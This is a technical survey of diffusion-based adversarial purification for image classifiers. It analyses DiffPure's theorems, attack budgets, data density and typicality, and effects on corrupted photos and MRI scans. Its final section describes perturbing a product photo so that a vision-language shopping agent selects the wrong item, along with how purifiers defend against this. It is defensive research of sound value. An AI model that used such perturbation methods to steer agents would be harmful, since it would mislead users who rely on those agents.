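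The posterior's densest point has no such randomness, but a purifier does not compute it. Its label can also differ from that of most samples, because a narrow peak can be very high and still contain little probability. This difference between height and probability matters greatly in thousands of dimensions. In the two-class example, where each class is a single point, choosing the most probable value gives the lowest possible overall error for a noised input. But at σ = 0.5 it misclassifies the rare class about 14 times as often as the common one, compared with nine times for sampling. Reducing randomness therefore lowers the total number of errors but puts a larger share of them on the rare class.

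### DiffPure's two theorems

Nie and colleagues justified DiffPure with two theorems, one about removing the attack and one about preserving the image.

Let p_t be the distribution of clean images noised to level t, and a_t the distribution of attacked images noised to the same level. The theorem about removal is that KL(p_t‖a_t) never increases with t. It falls at the rate

½·β(t)·E‖∇ log p_t(x) − ∇ log a_t(x)‖², with x drawn from p_t

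which is positive unless the two distributions are already the same.

Zollicoffer and colleagues give a simple proof that a discrete noising step cannot increase the KL divergence between the clean and attacked distributions. They expand the KL divergence between the clean and attacked joint distributions of (x_t, x_{t+1}) in two ways. Expanded forwards, it equals KL(p_t‖a_t), because both versions receive noise in the same way. Expanded backwards, it equals KL(p_{t+1}‖a_{t+1}) plus the average KL divergence between the clean and attacked distributions of x_t given x_{t+1}, which cannot be negative. So KL(p_{t+1}‖a_{t+1}) is at most KL(p_t‖a_t).

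Lee and Kim summarize the usual explanation, which is that noise brings the clean and adversarial distributions closer together, so the denoised images are likely to be similar. This explanation omits a necessary step: running the same exact reverse process on both distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The reverse process returns the noised clean distribution to p, so the divergence from p to the purified distribution is at most KL(p_{t*}‖a_{t*}).

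This bound is useful only if KL(p_{t*}‖a_{t*}) is small at the chosen t*, and the theorem does not give its size. The theorem also holds for any two distributions, such as photographs of dogs and photographs of cats. For two images at distance D, the divergence between their noisy copies is D²/(2σ²). Noise therefore reduces the effect of an attack and the effect of differences in real content at the same rate, so the attack disappears first only if it is smaller than those differences.

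Even a divergence of zero does not guarantee correct labels. Suppose half the data sit at −1 and half at +1, and an attacker swaps them. The clean and attacked distributions are identical at every noise level, yet every input has the wrong label. Such an attack would be far too large for the usual budgets, but it shows that a result about whole distributions cannot establish what happens to each image. Nguyen and colleagues also note that the theorem does not guarantee the original class.

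Liu and Wei tested the explanation experimentally, using FID instead of KL divergence. Purification brought the set of attacked images closer to the set of clean ones, but a lower FID did not consistently correspond to higher robust accuracy across several samplers and noise levels.

Nie and colleagues' other theorem bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. If the norm of the learned score never exceeds C_s/2, then with probability at least 1 − η,

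‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + σ·C_η + γ·C_s

Here γ is half the integral of β from 0 to t*, and C_η = √(2d + 4√(d·log(1/η)) + 4·log(1/η)). The last two terms of the bound grow with t*, which is the formal argument against using too much noise.

The bound is very loose. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the middle term alone is about 27.5. A distance of that size allows every pixel value to change by 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, enough to turn one picture into another. The right-hand side is also never smaller than ‖δ‖, as Li and colleagues point out, so the theorem cannot show that purification brings an attacked image closer to the original.

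In practice, purification moves an attacked image further from the clean original. Liu and Wei attacked CIFAR-10 images within the 8/255 budget and purified them with a standard random sampler. With pixels from −1 to 1, the average distance from the clean image rose from about 2.2 to 7.3. They conclude that purification does not work by restoring the original. We should expect this from the posterior formula, because a posterior sample replaces the fine detail that the noise destroyed with new detail. A distance of 7.3 corresponds to about 0.13 per pixel value, so the output is still close enough to the input for premise 2, though this does not show that it keeps the label.

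### How much of the attack the noise hides

We can measure how well DiffPure's noise hides an attack by adding noise to a clean image and its attacked version up to level t*, then computing the KL divergence between the distributions of their noisy copies. This divergence is ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) nats, where δ is the attack's perturbation.

In DiffPure's setting for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, σ is 0.34 and a full-budget perturbation has a length of 3.5, which gives a divergence of about 52 nats.

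The last column of the table shows how often an observer who knows both images would wrongly guess which one a noisy copy came from. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

| Attack | Length of δ | σ | KL divergence | Best possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full 8/255 ℓ∞ budget | 3.5 | 0.34 | 52 nats | 0.00002% |
| CIFAR-10, average attack measured by Liu and Wei | 2.2 | 0.34 | 20 nats | 0.08% |
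| CIFAR-10, full 0.5 ℓ2 budget | 1.0 | 0.26 | 7.6 nats | 2.5% |
| ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, full 4/255 ℓ∞ budget | 13.9 | 0.52 | 359 nats | Practically 0 |

The noise alone does not erase the attack in any of these settings. (These figures are for single images. The divergence between the whole distributions of clean and attacked images can be smaller, but it cannot exceed the average over the individual pairs.)

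Researchers have disagreed about whether noise destroys the perturbation. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* holds that enough noise will. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022) argues that the noised image still carries corrupted structure, so it starts from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as a guide. Li and colleagues also maintain that the distributions of clean and attacked images remain noticeably different after noise is added. They trained a diffusion model to turn noised attacked images into clean ones, which raised average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.4 percentage points over DiffPure. At DiffPure's settings, the calculation supports the view that much of the attack survives the noise.

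Much more noise would hide the attack, but it would usually remove the content too. Reducing the divergence for the full ℓ∞ budget to half a nat requires σ = 3.5. In Khilar's experiments on CIFAR-10, the class of a typical generated image was not yet determined at that noise level and became fixed only once σ had fallen to about 1.1. For the ℓ2 budget, σ = 1 would be enough, which is just below 1.1 but about four times DiffPure's setting.

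Purification can still succeed despite these figures, because the prior can outweigh the evidence for the attacked image. The 52 nats equal the margin ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) in the robust-region condition, so a correctly labelled image near the input must have at least about e^52 times the density of the attacked image. This margin is only about 0.025 bits for each of the 3,072 pixel values, whereas the CIFAR-10 models of Ho and colleagues needed about 3.7 bits to encode each value. An attack that made images even slightly less natural could therefore meet the condition. Whether purification works depends on how much less probable attacked images are than clean ones.

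### Choosing the noise level

A larger t* can help even though the noise does not hide the attack, because raising σ gives the prior more weight in the posterior. In the Gaussian example, a direction in which the data have a standard deviation of 0.1 retains 13% of a perturbation at t* = 0.075 and 8% at t* = 0.1. But giving the prior more weight also removes unusual features of the original image and makes a change of class more likely.

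Nie and colleagues observed both effects on CIFAR-10. As t* increased, accuracy on unattacked images fell steadily, for example from 91.0% at t* = 0.075 to 89.0% at t* = 0.1, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best t* depended on the attack and was highest, at 0.15, for attacks that move pixels instead of changing their brightness. A defender who does not know the attack therefore cannot choose the best t* in advance.

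Any purifier of this kind loses some accuracy on unattacked images. Li and colleagues measured 97.0% accuracy for an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and about 92.5% with DiffPure in front of it. An imperfect score function may explain part of the difference, but the two-class example shows that a perfect score function would not remove it entirely.

A single t* may also not suit every image. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the noise level separately for each input. According to *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, that method bases the level on the magnitude of the learned score. This relies on the network giving an informative score for an attacked image, which the training loss does not guarantee.

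### A learned score and an unusual starting point

The posterior theorem assumes that the score is exact. For a trained network, Xiao and colleagues state that the KL divergence between the exact posterior and the actual output distribution equals the squared score error, averaged over noised data and added up over noise levels. They conclude that a smaller training loss brings the two distributions closer.

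This result does not hold for a fixed input. The proof compares reverse processes that start from one point, so it should average the error over the paths from that point. That average equals the average over noised data only if the starting points follow p_t. As with the convergence theorems, a small average error over noised data does not limit the error along the paths from one chosen start.

DensePure's theorem starts from the input itself, which after a full-budget ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 lies at most 3.5 from the original, far inside the supervision shell at 18.8. The probability that a noised draw from p lands that close to any given point is below 10^(−1000). The network receives an image with no added noise, but a noise level that implies a lot of it. Bayes' rule still gives the exact answer for this input, but training hardly constrains the network's output.

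Trained networks can still behave reasonably from such a starting point. Liu and Wei tested purifiers that run only the reverse process, without adding noise first. On CIFAR-10, the outputs were at a distance of about 6.2 from the clean images, compared with 7.3 when noise was added. Xiao and colleagues add Gaussian noise before the reverse process when they measure DensePure's certified accuracy, so their implementation starts from a more typical point than the theorem assumes.

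The choice of sampler also matters. Nie and colleagues tried sampling from a posterior of the same form with Langevin dynamics, using only the score for clean images. This gave 87.4% accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, close to DiffPure's 89.0%, but its robust accuracy under the attacks they tested was 38.5%, compared with DiffPure's 70.6%. They suggest that the score for clean images is less reliable on noisy or perturbed inputs. The best setting in their search also made the Gaussian factor almost flat, so that factor did little to keep the output near the input.

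DiffPure's starting points are more like the network's training inputs. After a full-budget ℓ∞ attack, the noised image is only about 0.3 further from the clean original than an ordinary noised copy is, which is slightly more than the thickness of the shell. It is unusual mainly along the direction the attacker chose.

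## Whether adversarial inputs lie outside the data distribution

Premise 3 is that an attacked image is less probable under the data distribution p than the clean image it came from. Otherwise, an accurate purifier would not favor the clean image. Small pixel-level attacks usually make an image less probable, but attackers can find misclassified images that are plausible under p, and some alterations raise an image's density under p.

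### Evidence that attacks leave the distribution

Song and colleagues (2017) proposed in *PixelDefend* that classifiers fail on adversarial images because these lie in low-probability regions, where the classifier had few training examples. They tested this with PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that gives an image's exact likelihood. They trained it on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, then ranked each new image's likelihood among those of the N training images. If k training images are no more likely than the new one, its p-value is (k+1)/(N+1). These p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 for new images drawn from the training distribution, and they nearly were for unaltered test images.

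Song and colleagues then changed each test image by up to 8/255 per pixel value, using either random noise or one of four attacks on a ResNet classifier. All five methods lowered the images' likelihoods. But random noise reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, while two of the attacks reduced it to 0%. Low likelihood alone therefore does not make an image adversarial.

The purifier PixelDefend replaces each pixel value in turn with the most probable value within 16 brightness levels of it. This raised an ordinary ResNet's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%. An adversarially trained ResNet with PixelDefend reached 70%, compared with 32% for the best earlier defence tested. These attacks targeted only the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports an attack on the purifier and classifier together that cut the 46% to 9%.

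Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found geometric evidence for the same premise. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and distortions. Because they knew how each image was generated, they could find the possible letter image nearest to any attacked image. It was almost always the original, so the attacks had left the surface of possible images (the data manifold) nearly at right angles. Here, returning to the nearest point on the surface would undo the attack. Their attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

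### Adversarial examples on the data surface

Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples that stay on the surface. They define these as images that the classifier gets wrong even though the original label is still the most probable under p. They encoded an image as a short list of numbers, used gradients to change those numbers so that the classifier's error rose, and decoded the result. For the letters, the decoder was the exact procedure that had generated them. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they trained a separate generative model for each class, which should keep the true label from changing.

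The resulting changes were meaningful, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar, and were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The learned decoders were imperfect, and most of the altered faces were not very realistic, so the evidence is strongest for the letters, where the surface is known.

When Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on more images, the success rate of these attacks fell along with the test error, while that of ordinary attacks barely changed. They conclude that adversarial examples on the surface are generalization errors, meaning mistakes on images that p could have produced. A purifier that samples from p perfectly would not prevent these errors, because they violate premise 4, that the classifier is accurate on p.

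### Rare errors close to every point

An accurate classifier makes few such errors, but in high dimensions they can still lie close to almost every input. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) showed this with points drawn uniformly from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point came from made no errors on 20 million new ones.

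Gilmer and colleagues then used gradients to search for errors, keeping each point on the sphere where it started. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved a limit that holds for any classifier. If it mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

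Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The arrangement that keeps errors furthest away puts them all in one cap around a pole. But in 500 dimensions nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to its equator, so even a cap covering 1% of the area reaches to within 0.10 of the equator. With an error rate of one in ten million, the limit is still only 0.23.

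Real images do not follow this limit closely. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that made errors on 0.7% of images, at an average distance of 1.3. They also constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data at an average distance of about 6.6. Digit classifiers could therefore become much more robust without becoming more accurate. The spheres show only that rare errors can be close, not that they must be close in photographs.

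### How an exact purifier treats plausible errors

The robust-region condition requires the clean image to have a higher density than the attacked one. All points on a sphere have the same density, so an attack that moves the image along the sphere never meets this condition.

The purifier still changes the input by drawing a random point nearby, which can correct an error by chance. Suppose a classifier mislabels a cap covering 1% of the inner sphere, and the purifier adds noise with a total length of a third of the radius. An attacker who moves a typical point by 0.10 just reaches the cap, and the purified point is still inside it about 30% of the time. If the attacker moves the point by 0.21, the purified point is inside the cap almost every time, even though the noise is longer than the perturbation. On unattacked draws from the sphere, purification leaves the error rate at 1%, because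 the outputs follow the same distribution as the inputs.

Attackers do not need to know the data surface exactly to exploit this. Stutz and colleagues cite earlier work that used generative models to make adversarial images look more natural, and Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, list generative models among the current alternatives to changing pixels directly. Newer attacks use diffusion models, steering the sampler towards images that look natural but that the classifier mislabels. If the attacker's model and the purifier's model learned from similar data, the purifier has little reason to treat such an image as unusual. (Steering can also push the sampler into improbable regions, so an image that looks natural to people need not be typical of p.)

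### Density and typicality

Images from outside the distribution can have very high likelihood, although the PixelDefend experiment treats low likelihood as a sign that an image lies outside it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10. It needed 3.46 bits per pixel value for CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.39 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers that was not in its training data. Over 3,072 pixel values, this makes a typical SVHN image about 2^3300 times as dense as a typical CIFAR-10 image. Images of a single colour had even higher density, at 0.59 bits per pixel value.

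Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the variance of the pixels. The two datasets have similar average images, but SVHN varies less around its average. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's log-density at the shared average, the difference in expected log-density is approximately

½·Tr(H·(Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR))

where the Σ are the covariances of the two datasets. For a simplified version of Glow, they showed that this is positive whatever the model's parameters. In effect, the house numbers sit inside the cloud of CIFAR-10 images, nearer its dense centre. Moving the pixels of any image towards grey raised its likelihood too.

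A point can have high density and still almost never occur, because the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) gives the example of a Gaussian centred on an all-grey image. In 3,072 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1, almost all draws lie about 55.4 from the centre. The density at the centre is e^1536 times as high as at that distance. But a ball around the centre with half that radius has only 2^(−3072) of the volume of the full ball, so the chance of a draw landing in it is below 10^(−250).

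The draws come from the typical set, which contains the images whose −log p(x) is close to its average, the entropy H(p). An image can fall outside this set because its density is too low or too high. PixelDefend's p-value detects only the first case, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that PixelCNN detects changes that lower the likelihood more easily than those that raise it.

Diffusion models can also assign higher likelihood to images unlike their training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gave a random CIFAR-10 image a higher estimated likelihood than a random image of a house number only 9% of the time. The paper then develops a different test for unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) finds that five kinds of model, including a diffusion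 model, all assign higher density to smoother, more compressible images. Three of the five ranked images similarly after training only on the 10% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest density.

This weakens the PixelDefend evidence for premise 3. Attacks and random noise both add fine detail, which lowers the likelihood under these models whether or not the detail affects the classifier. The PixelDefend result supports premise 3 for attacks that add detail, but an attack that removes detail could raise the likelihood.

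### The densest images are blurs and cartoons

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the images with the highest density under a diffusion model. They ran the usual sampler down to a chosen noise level, then completed the reverse process without adding fresh noise. This finds the highest-density image exactly only when the data are Gaussian, but on CIFAR-10, at every noise level they tried, the result had a higher likelihood than all 512 ordinary samples from the same starting point.

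On larger images, the noise-free stage produced blank images when it started at high noise, cartoon-like drawings when it started at moderate noise, and blurred photographs when it started at low noise. The training data contained no cartoons. Blurring real photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Across 1,344 images with seven degrees of blur, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how far the images could be compressed.

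This is because a patch of grass can have an enormous number of textures, and the probability is divided among them, so each exact texture gets very little. A smooth green patch has far fewer variants, so it can have a higher density than any one texture, even if smooth patches are rare.

A purifier that looks for the most probable image therefore tends to remove real detail along with the attack. Song and colleagues warned that PixelDefend turns every input into the same "mode image" if it is allowed to change pixels too much. DiffPure avoids this problem because it draws a sample, and samples come from the typical set. It is misleading in this respect to describe purification as moving images towards regions of high density, since a purifier that fully succeeded would return blurs.

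In practice the search stops well before the global maximum, and how much harm it does depends on the data. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared DiffPure with a purifier that directly increases the likelihood under a diffusion model. On unattacked CIFAR-10 images, likelihood maximization gave 85% accuracy and DiffPure 89%. On GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes, likelihood maximization gave 93% and DiffPure 89%. Traffic signs consist mostly of flat colours and clear outlines, so they may lose less from simplification.

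### Blur, occlusion and distortion

An attacker can also blur an image, cover part of it or bend its shapes. Any such change can be written as x_a = x + δ, but δ may be very large. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image contains a sharp vertical edge between black and white, and the attacker moves it sideways by one pixel. This changes 96 pixel values by 2 each on the scale from −1 to 1, so δ has a length of 19.6, compared with 3.5 for the full 8/255 budget. At DiffPure's noise level, the margin ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) in the robust-region condition rises from 52 nats to about 1,650. To meet the condition, the data density at the original would have to be about e^1650 times the density at the shifted image, even though the shifted image looks just as natural.

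Nan and colleagues tested purifiers against three such attacks on 32-by-32-pixel images. One blurred the image with an adjustable 5-by-5 filter, another placed a 7-by-7 patch at the centre, and the third shifted pixels along a smooth field. They optimized each attack against the defence being tested and used 512 test images from each dataset. The table gives robust accuracy, with ordinary additive attacks for comparison.

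| Dataset and alteration | No defence | DiffPure | Likelihood maximization | NAPPure | NAPPure-joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blur | 9.6% | 59.4% | 60.2% | 66.4% | 60.5% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 10.7% | 69.7% | 36.1% | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10, distortion | 0% | 23.1% | 13.1% | 48.2% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10, additive (8/255) | 0% | 79.1% | 70.1% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| GTSRB, blur | 57.4% | 61.5% | 53.3% | 86.9% | 76.2% |
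| GTSRB, patch | 13.7% | 46.3% | 13.7% | 74.2% | 57.2% |
| GTSRB, distortion | 1.6% | 21.9% | 8.8% | 51.4% | 37.4% |
| GTSRB, additive (24/255) | 3.1% | 60.7% | 79.1% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

DiffPure helped in every case, but much less against distortion than against additive attacks, and for blurred traffic signs it was barely better than no defence. Likelihood maximization made the results for blurred signs slightly worse. We would expect this if blurring raises an image's density, because sharpening the image would then not raise it further.

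NAPPure, the method that Nan and colleagues propose, includes the alteration in its model. If f(x, e) is the result of applying an alteration with parameters e to a clean image x, the method searches for the x and e that maximize

log p(x) + log p(e) + log p(x_a | x, e)

The first term, estimated with a diffusion model, favours probable images. The second favours mild alterations, and the third requires f(x, e) to match the image received. A blurred photograph may have a higher probability density than a sharp one, but if the possible alterations include blurring, a sharp image with a suitable filter can also account for the input. When the alteration is additive and every size is equally likely, any x can match the input exactly with the right e. The last two terms then no longer affect the choice of x, which leaves only likelihood maximization.

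NAPPure's best results depend on the defender knowing which kind of alteration the attacker used. Nan and colleagues also used attacked images to tune the weights of the terms separately for each experiment. With NAPPure-joint, the defender needs to know only that the alteration comes from a set of four kinds. NAPPure-joint did worse than NAPPure on every attack that used one kind, but when the attacker combined all four at reduced strength on GTSRB, it reached 54.5%, compared with 37.1% for NAPPure and 30.0% for DiffPure.

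Ordinary purification can work against attacks made outside pixel space. Amerehi and Healy attacked ImageNet classifiers by changing the strength and phase of an image's frequency components while keeping the total change in its pixels small. They optimized these attacks against the classifier alone, and DiffPure with its usual settings was highly effective against them.

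## What a purifier does to inputs unlike its training data

A purifier also receives unattacked images that differ from everything its diffusion model trained on, such as drawings, web pages, new kinds of objects or photographs taken in fog. A perfect sampler of the purifier's data distribution p would damage these out-of-distribution images, because it could only return images from p. Trained networks sample p imperfectly, which is often an advantage on such inputs.

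### Replacement and extrapolation

In the two-class example, 10% of the data is at −1 and 90% is at +1. An input at 0 belongs to a class absent from training, so an exact posterior sampler replaces it with −1 or +1. If no noise is added to the input, the sampler returns +1 90% of the time, whatever noise level it is set to, because 0 is equally far from both values and only their frequencies in the data affect the result.

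A learned denoiser may behave differently. It learns only from noised training images, so its output on other inputs depends on how the network extrapolates. Removing light noise is mostly a local task. The network needs little more than the neighbouring pixels to clean up an edge, and edges look much the same in photographs of dogs and of keyboards. A network that has learned to clean up edges this way could leave an unfamiliar object intact.

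Heng and colleagues found signs of such extrapolation. They ran the probability flow equation from image to noise, using networks trained on ImageNet or on CelebA faces. If the learned score is right for an image, the endpoint should look like Gaussian noise. The endpoints roughly did, even for datasets that the network had never trained on, although some kept traces of the original picture. They judged the endpoints by eye, so the result shows only that the learned score stays roughly usable on unfamiliar images.

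In *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024), Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues wanted a diffusion model to fail on unfamiliar objects in a scene, so that its errors would reveal them. But a U-Net, the usual convolutional design for a denoiser, can reconstruct an unfamiliar object's features from the features around it, so they used a network that processes each location separately.

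A rough condition shows when unfamiliar content survives. Suppose the learned score is the score of some density p̃, which need not be zero at the unfamiliar image x_u. Let x′ be a familiar image at distance D from it. If the purifier receives x_u and adds no noise, the posterior density is higher at x_u than at x′ when

log(p̃(x′)/p̃(x_u)) < D²/(2σ²)

This is the robust-region condition with the roles reversed, because the purifier now has to keep the image it receives instead of rejecting it. The left side measures how much more probable the familiar image is under the model than the unfamiliar one, and the right side measures the evidence in the input. More noise weakens that evidence and makes replacement more likely. For an exact model of p, the left side is infinite, so the purifier replaces unfamiliar content at any noise level.

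### Corrupted photographs

Replacing the unfamiliar part of an image is useful when that part is damage. In *Back to the Source*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs to repair corrupted ones before classification. They tested it on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to the ImageNet validation images. The results below are for the most severe level of corruption.

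With t* = 0.15, DiffPure lowered a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy on corrupted images from 18.7% to 16.8%. The stronger classifiers lost more, and one fell from 45.6% to 32.7%. Gao and colleagues explain that the corruption is often entangled with the features that identify the class, so no single noise level removes the corruption and keeps the features.

Diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA) adds a correction to each reverse step. It estimates the clean image from the current noisy one, blurs both the estimate and the original input, and adjusts the noisy image to bring the two blurred versions closer together. This keeps the coarse structure close to the input while the diffusion model rebuilds the fine detail. DDA then averages the classifier's confidence on the original and repaired images, which limits the harm when the repair goes wrong. DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 29.7%.

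*SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy separately for each corruption. Each figure except the averages comes from 500 images, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

| Corruption | No repair | DiffPure | DDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.2% | 5.0% | 50.4% |
| Pixelation | 30.4% | 24.6% | 47.8% |
| Elastic distortion | 14.6% | 18.6% | 34.2% |
| JPEG compression | 43.2% | 43.2% | 50.2% |
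| Frost | 20.8% | 12.8% | 27.6% |
| Defocus blur | 12.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Fog | 21.4% | 1.6% | 18.6% |
| Low contrast | 3.0% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Average of all 15 | 18.4% | 12.9% | 31.1% |

DDA's largest gains are on corruptions that add or scramble fine detail. DiffPure did not help with noise, probably because its network removes only about as much noise as the procedure added and keeps the rest as part of the picture, even though that noise is unlike the training data.

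Fog lowers the contrast between an object and its background. If contrast falls to a tenth, the evidence D²/(2σ²) that separates two possible objects falls to a hundredth. DiffPure's noise can then hide the object, and the reverse process replaces it with something else. The haze itself is smooth and also occurs in ordinary photographs, so the prior does little to remove it. DDA preserves coarse structure, which includes the fog. Gao and colleagues note that without the averaging step, accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images would have dropped sharply.

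Yu and colleagues give an example in which the repair added something new. The classifier labeled a frost-covered photograph of a fire salamander as a garden spider, but the correct label was still among its top five. DDA strengthened the frost pattern, after which the classifier's top prediction was "spider web" and the salamander was no longer in its top 25.

The paper's own method runs four reverse processes in parallel and favours those whose images the classifier most readily assigns to one of its initial guesses. This raised average accuracy only from 31.1% to 31.6%. Even steering with the true label, which no real system has, gave an average of only 33.5%, and accuracy on fog was 18.2%, still below accuracy without repair. Better steering therefore cannot raise accuracy much once noise has removed the object from the image.

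Changing the input and updating the classifier together may help more than changing the input alone. In *Turn Down the Noise*, Raman, Kannan and colleagues (2023) did both on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and outperformed the best input-only method by an average of 18%.

Gao and colleagues also warn that a model trained on biased data may push inputs towards those biases and remove important or sensitive attributes. Even a perfect model would do this to rare images, as the two-class example shows.

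### Tumours and invented anatomy

Medical imaging offers a clearer test of replacement, because researchers can check whether a known tumour remains in the output. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) measures an image's spatial frequencies, and a faster scan measures fewer of them. A diffusion model trained on earlier scans can fill in the missing frequencies. But if nearly all of those scans were of healthy people, the model may replace a tumour with healthy tissue.

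Tricard, Brandstätter and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly*, tested this with real brain tumours, simulated fast scans and models trained only on tumour-free images. For a simple Gaussian model, they show that the prior multiplies any departure from normal anatomy by

r/(1 + r)

where r is the variance of normal anatomy divided by the variance of the measurement noise. In the notation used for purifiers, r = s²/σ², and the factor is s²/(s² + σ²), exactly the share of an adversarial perturbation that survives purification. The mathematics that removes an attack therefore also removes a tumour. Both are departures from normal images, and the prior contains no information about which ones matter.

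To protect tumours, Tricard and colleagues fixed the parts of the image that the scanner had measured reliably and let the model generate only the rest. They tested this with eight samplers, using a quarter of the usual measurements. At detection thresholds set on healthy scans, average sensitivity to tumours rose from 20.2% to 44.1%. A fairer comparison is at an equal rate of false alarms (one for every four image slices), where it rose from 38.8% to 47.5%. The measurements already contained evidence of these additional tumours, but the unprotected samplers had weakened it.

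The reverse error is adding structures that the patient does not have. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) attributes these structures to the diffusion prior, which fills in whatever the measurements do not determine. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) points out that they can closely resemble real anatomy, which makes them dangerous for diagnosis.

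Other kinds of models can fail in these ways too. In an experiment in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), a U-Net reconstructed fast brain scans to which the experimenters had added a small detail. The detail barely affected the measurements, and the reconstruction was almost the same as without it. No method can recover what the scanner did not record. A purifier has a similar problem with fine detail that its own noise has drowned out.

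Some diffusion priors still work on unfamiliar anatomy. *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) applied its model to brain scans that differed from the training data in anatomy and contrast. The model beat total variation, a standard method that needs no training data, by about 2 decibels, or about 37% less squared error. Another learned method's typical error exceeded the brightest value in the image. The successful model describes images through the responses of learned convolutional filters. These filters respond to local patterns, which different organs may share, and this would explain why the model transferred well.

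### Web pages and photographed text

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of extrapolation in a purifier. It tests purifiers on the images given to a vision-language agent, a model that takes actions based on images. The agent's two tasks were to answer questions about text in photographs and to choose a requested product from five photos on a web-shop page. The diffusion model was trained on 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet photographs.

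Their main purifier, DC-4, adds noise up to t = 0.4 in the region that the agent's network responds to most, and up to t = 0.2 in the rest of the image. On DiffPure's schedule, these levels correspond to σ = 2.0 and 0.72. DC-4 then denoises the image in four steps.

Lin and colleagues cut each image into overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, purified the tiles and blended them back together. This lowered the agent's accuracy on the text questions by 4.0 percentage points. Shrinking the whole image to 256 by 256 pixels and then purifying it with the same steps lowered accuracy by 35.7 points. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, the drops were 5.9 points with tiling and 41.5 points with shrinking.

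The condition above helps explain the difference. Suppose two letters differ in 60 pixels, which are black in one and white in the other. With three colour values per pixel, D² is 60 × 3 × 2² = 720, and at t = 0.4 the evidence for the right letter is about 88 nats. Shrinking the image to a quarter of its width and height leaves about four of those pixels and 5.5 nats of evidence, so the model's prior can determine which letter it outputs. Shrinking also blurs small text before the purifier adds any noise.

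The result for tiles is evidence of extrapolation, since a close-up of lettering is unlike most ImageNet photographs, though some of them contain signs and labels. Lin and colleagues obtained the 4.0-point loss by purifying each photograph 20 times and taking a vote among the agent's answers. A single purified copy lowered the score by 10.8 points on average. The copies led to different answers on some questions, so the sampler was evidently altering some of the text at random, and voting hid part of the damage. With a second agent model, the tiled purifier lowered the score by about 26.5 points and the resized version by 58.8. Tiling preserves text much better than resizing does, but the loss is still large for some agents.

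On the shop pages, an attacker perturbed the photo of one wrong product so that the agent would choose it. The attacker knew the agent's model but not the purifier, and could change each pixel value by up to 64/255, eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The attacker also optimized the perturbations to withstand JPEG compression, rescaling, blur and noise, which images often undergo on the web. With DC-4, the agent's accuracy under attack was 85.0%. Lin and colleagues also tested simple filters (JPEG compression, coarser colours and light noise) that lowered accuracy on clean pages no more than DC-4 did. With the best of these, accuracy under attack was 40.0%.

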